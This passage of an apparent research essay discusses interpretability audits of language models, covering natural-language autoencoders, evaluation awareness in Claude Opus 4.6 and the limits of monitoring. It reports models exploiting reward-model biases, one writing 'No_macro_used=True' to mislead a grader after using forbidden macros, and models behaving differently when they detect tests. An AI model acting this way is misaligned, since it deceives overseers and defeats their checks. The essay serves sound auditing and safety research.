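Chocolate appears only in recipes, but the motive behind it can be active in every domain where the model exploits a bias. In a typical success, the agent came across one bias, read the NLA's descriptions of that reply, and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models. The agent could therefore learn the shared cause from one narrow domain, but not where the other biases were. Auditors couldn't use other domains in this way to find a behaviour with no shared cause, such as a response to one secret password. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a model might be unable to put such a trigger into words, in which case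 an NLA could miss it.

The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not their common cause. Auditors should therefore report which layers they examined as well as which inputs.

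### Claude Opus 4.6 before release

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this work investigated a known fault in early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as though it were the user's native language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response in the original language.

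In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features influence the model's output, supported this account.

An auditor diagnosing a known fault needs to cover only the transcripts where it occurs, but one reporting that a fault is absent needs much more coverage. For example, an auditor may want to rule out evaluation awareness, in which a model internally treats a situation as a test, because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass every test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for it in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about a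 model's testing. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any token referred to a test.

In ten of the 16 evaluations, this measure classified more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of a test. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

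The sample was too sparse for at least one evaluation. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected test awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing. The model's remarks about being tested took up only a small part of responses that were thousands of tokens long. If a remark occupies 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 has about a 22% chance of including any of it. Sampling more tokens would not fully solve the problem, because even the descriptions of tokens next to the remarks often didn't mention a test.

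NLAs also require a lot of computation. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors can therefore examine only parts of the long transcripts that are common in real audits. The descriptions also contain many false details, so the researchers trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single claims.

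System cards since then have reported more findings about reasoning that models don't write down. In a training transcript from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, the model used a macro although the instructions ruled macros out, then added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's output described this as a trick to mislead a grader. A single transcript shows that this happens, but not how often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, according to the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

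### Whether audits should test behaviour alone

In AuditBench, none of the three best tools used the model's internals. Behavioural tests also have a strong theoretical advantage, because a model's output already combines the effects of all its components, including any second function a component has and any parallel routes. An auditor who tests behaviour directly therefore needs only one of the three premises, the one about tested domains.

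That premise is still a problem, because random tests bound the failure rate only for inputs from the same source. The premise also has to cover the test situation. If a model behaves differently when it treats a conversation as a test, no number of tests will reveal how it behaves in use. The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that some models represent ordinary benchmarks as tests.

Outside monitoring is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) uses the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests to track the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Lindsey cites a similar report from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

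AuditBench gives little evidence that internal methods already make up for this. On models trained more strongly against confessing, internal tools lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Even for hostility to regulation, where SAEs helped, two of the automated prompting tools did better, with 15 successes out of 16. The NLA work gives better support for examining a model's internals, since it found a hidden motive without the training data and signs of evaluation awareness that the text didn't contain.

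For now, auditors should rely mainly on behavioural tests to measure how often a model misbehaves. Internal methods are most useful for suggesting which domains to test and for checking whether the model detects that it is being tested.

### Whether full coverage is a realistic aim

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain completely how models work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies models at levels of abstraction other than single components.

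Lindsey's reasons include the growing difficulty of monitoring models from outside and a series of incidents, some involving attacks on real computer systems, that needed investigation. These are reasons to do other work sooner. They don't imply that a complete account is impossible, but they make it less likely that auditors will have one soon. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help to make advanced AI safe (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

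In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata blames ordinary design problems, not superposition, for the apparent disorder in InceptionV1, an image model that shaped the field's early views. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

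*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply by testingthewaters (2026), summarises further results from Goodfire. In one, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in MoE models raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons were also active in just one kind of context, for one kind of reason. If this holds up, auditors will have far fewer additional functions to find than the studies of attention heads suggest.

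An average loss can still hide a large increase in one domain. If the whole 2.9% increase fell on 1% of tokens, and those tokens had started with an average loss, their loss would almost quadruple. Several neurons can also share the same job, even when each has only one clear job. Finding neurons with one clear job would make the premise about second jobs much safer, but not the other two premises.

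Full coverage is probably out of reach for current models, but an audit can be useful without it. Not knowing how much of a component's effect has been explained undermines an audit. An auditor who has explained 60% of the effect, and knows which 60%, can limit the conclusions to that part.

### What a coverage statement would contain

An auditor could publish the relevant figures alongside each explanation. This invented example concerns a head that makes a model accept users' mistaken corrections.

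| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Scope of the claim | English conversations of up to 8,000 tokens |
| Domains sampled | 600 conversations from each of 20 listed domains, plus 10,000 chosen at random from ordinary use |
| Share of effect explained | 71% over the random conversations; an unrelated explanation scores 38% |
| Worst domain | Medical questions, 22%; repeated draws from one domain differ by up to 6 points |
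| Estimated unseen mass | 0.12%, from 12 behaviours that each occurred once in 10,000 activations |
| Parallel components checked | Mistaken corrections accepted: 40% normally, 31% without this head, 12% without it and nine others; 660 heads not tested |

Most readers who see the last row would not conclude that removing the head fixes the problem. The model still accepts 31% of mistaken corrections without the head, and 12% without all ten heads, so either untested components contribute or the rest of the model compensates. The table also supports the more modest conclusion that the head is one of several causes and the explanation is reasonably good outside medicine.

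The 71% is less impressive given that an unrelated explanation scores more than half as much. The 22% for medicine is too far below 71% to be explained by noise of 6 points. The estimate of unseen mass has to come from the random conversations, with one activation from each, because the auditor chose the proportions of the 20 listed domains.

If the auditor relies on a probe or an NLA, the statement should also include the layers and token positions examined, the range of input lengths, and the kinds of input in the training data, as in the list that Kramár and colleagues published. If the audit tested behaviour, the auditor should add any evidence about whether the model treated the inputs as tests.

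The auditor should also publish the score and total effect for every listed domain, not just the worst one, so that a user with an unusual mix of inputs, such as a hospital, can recalculate the share of effect explained.
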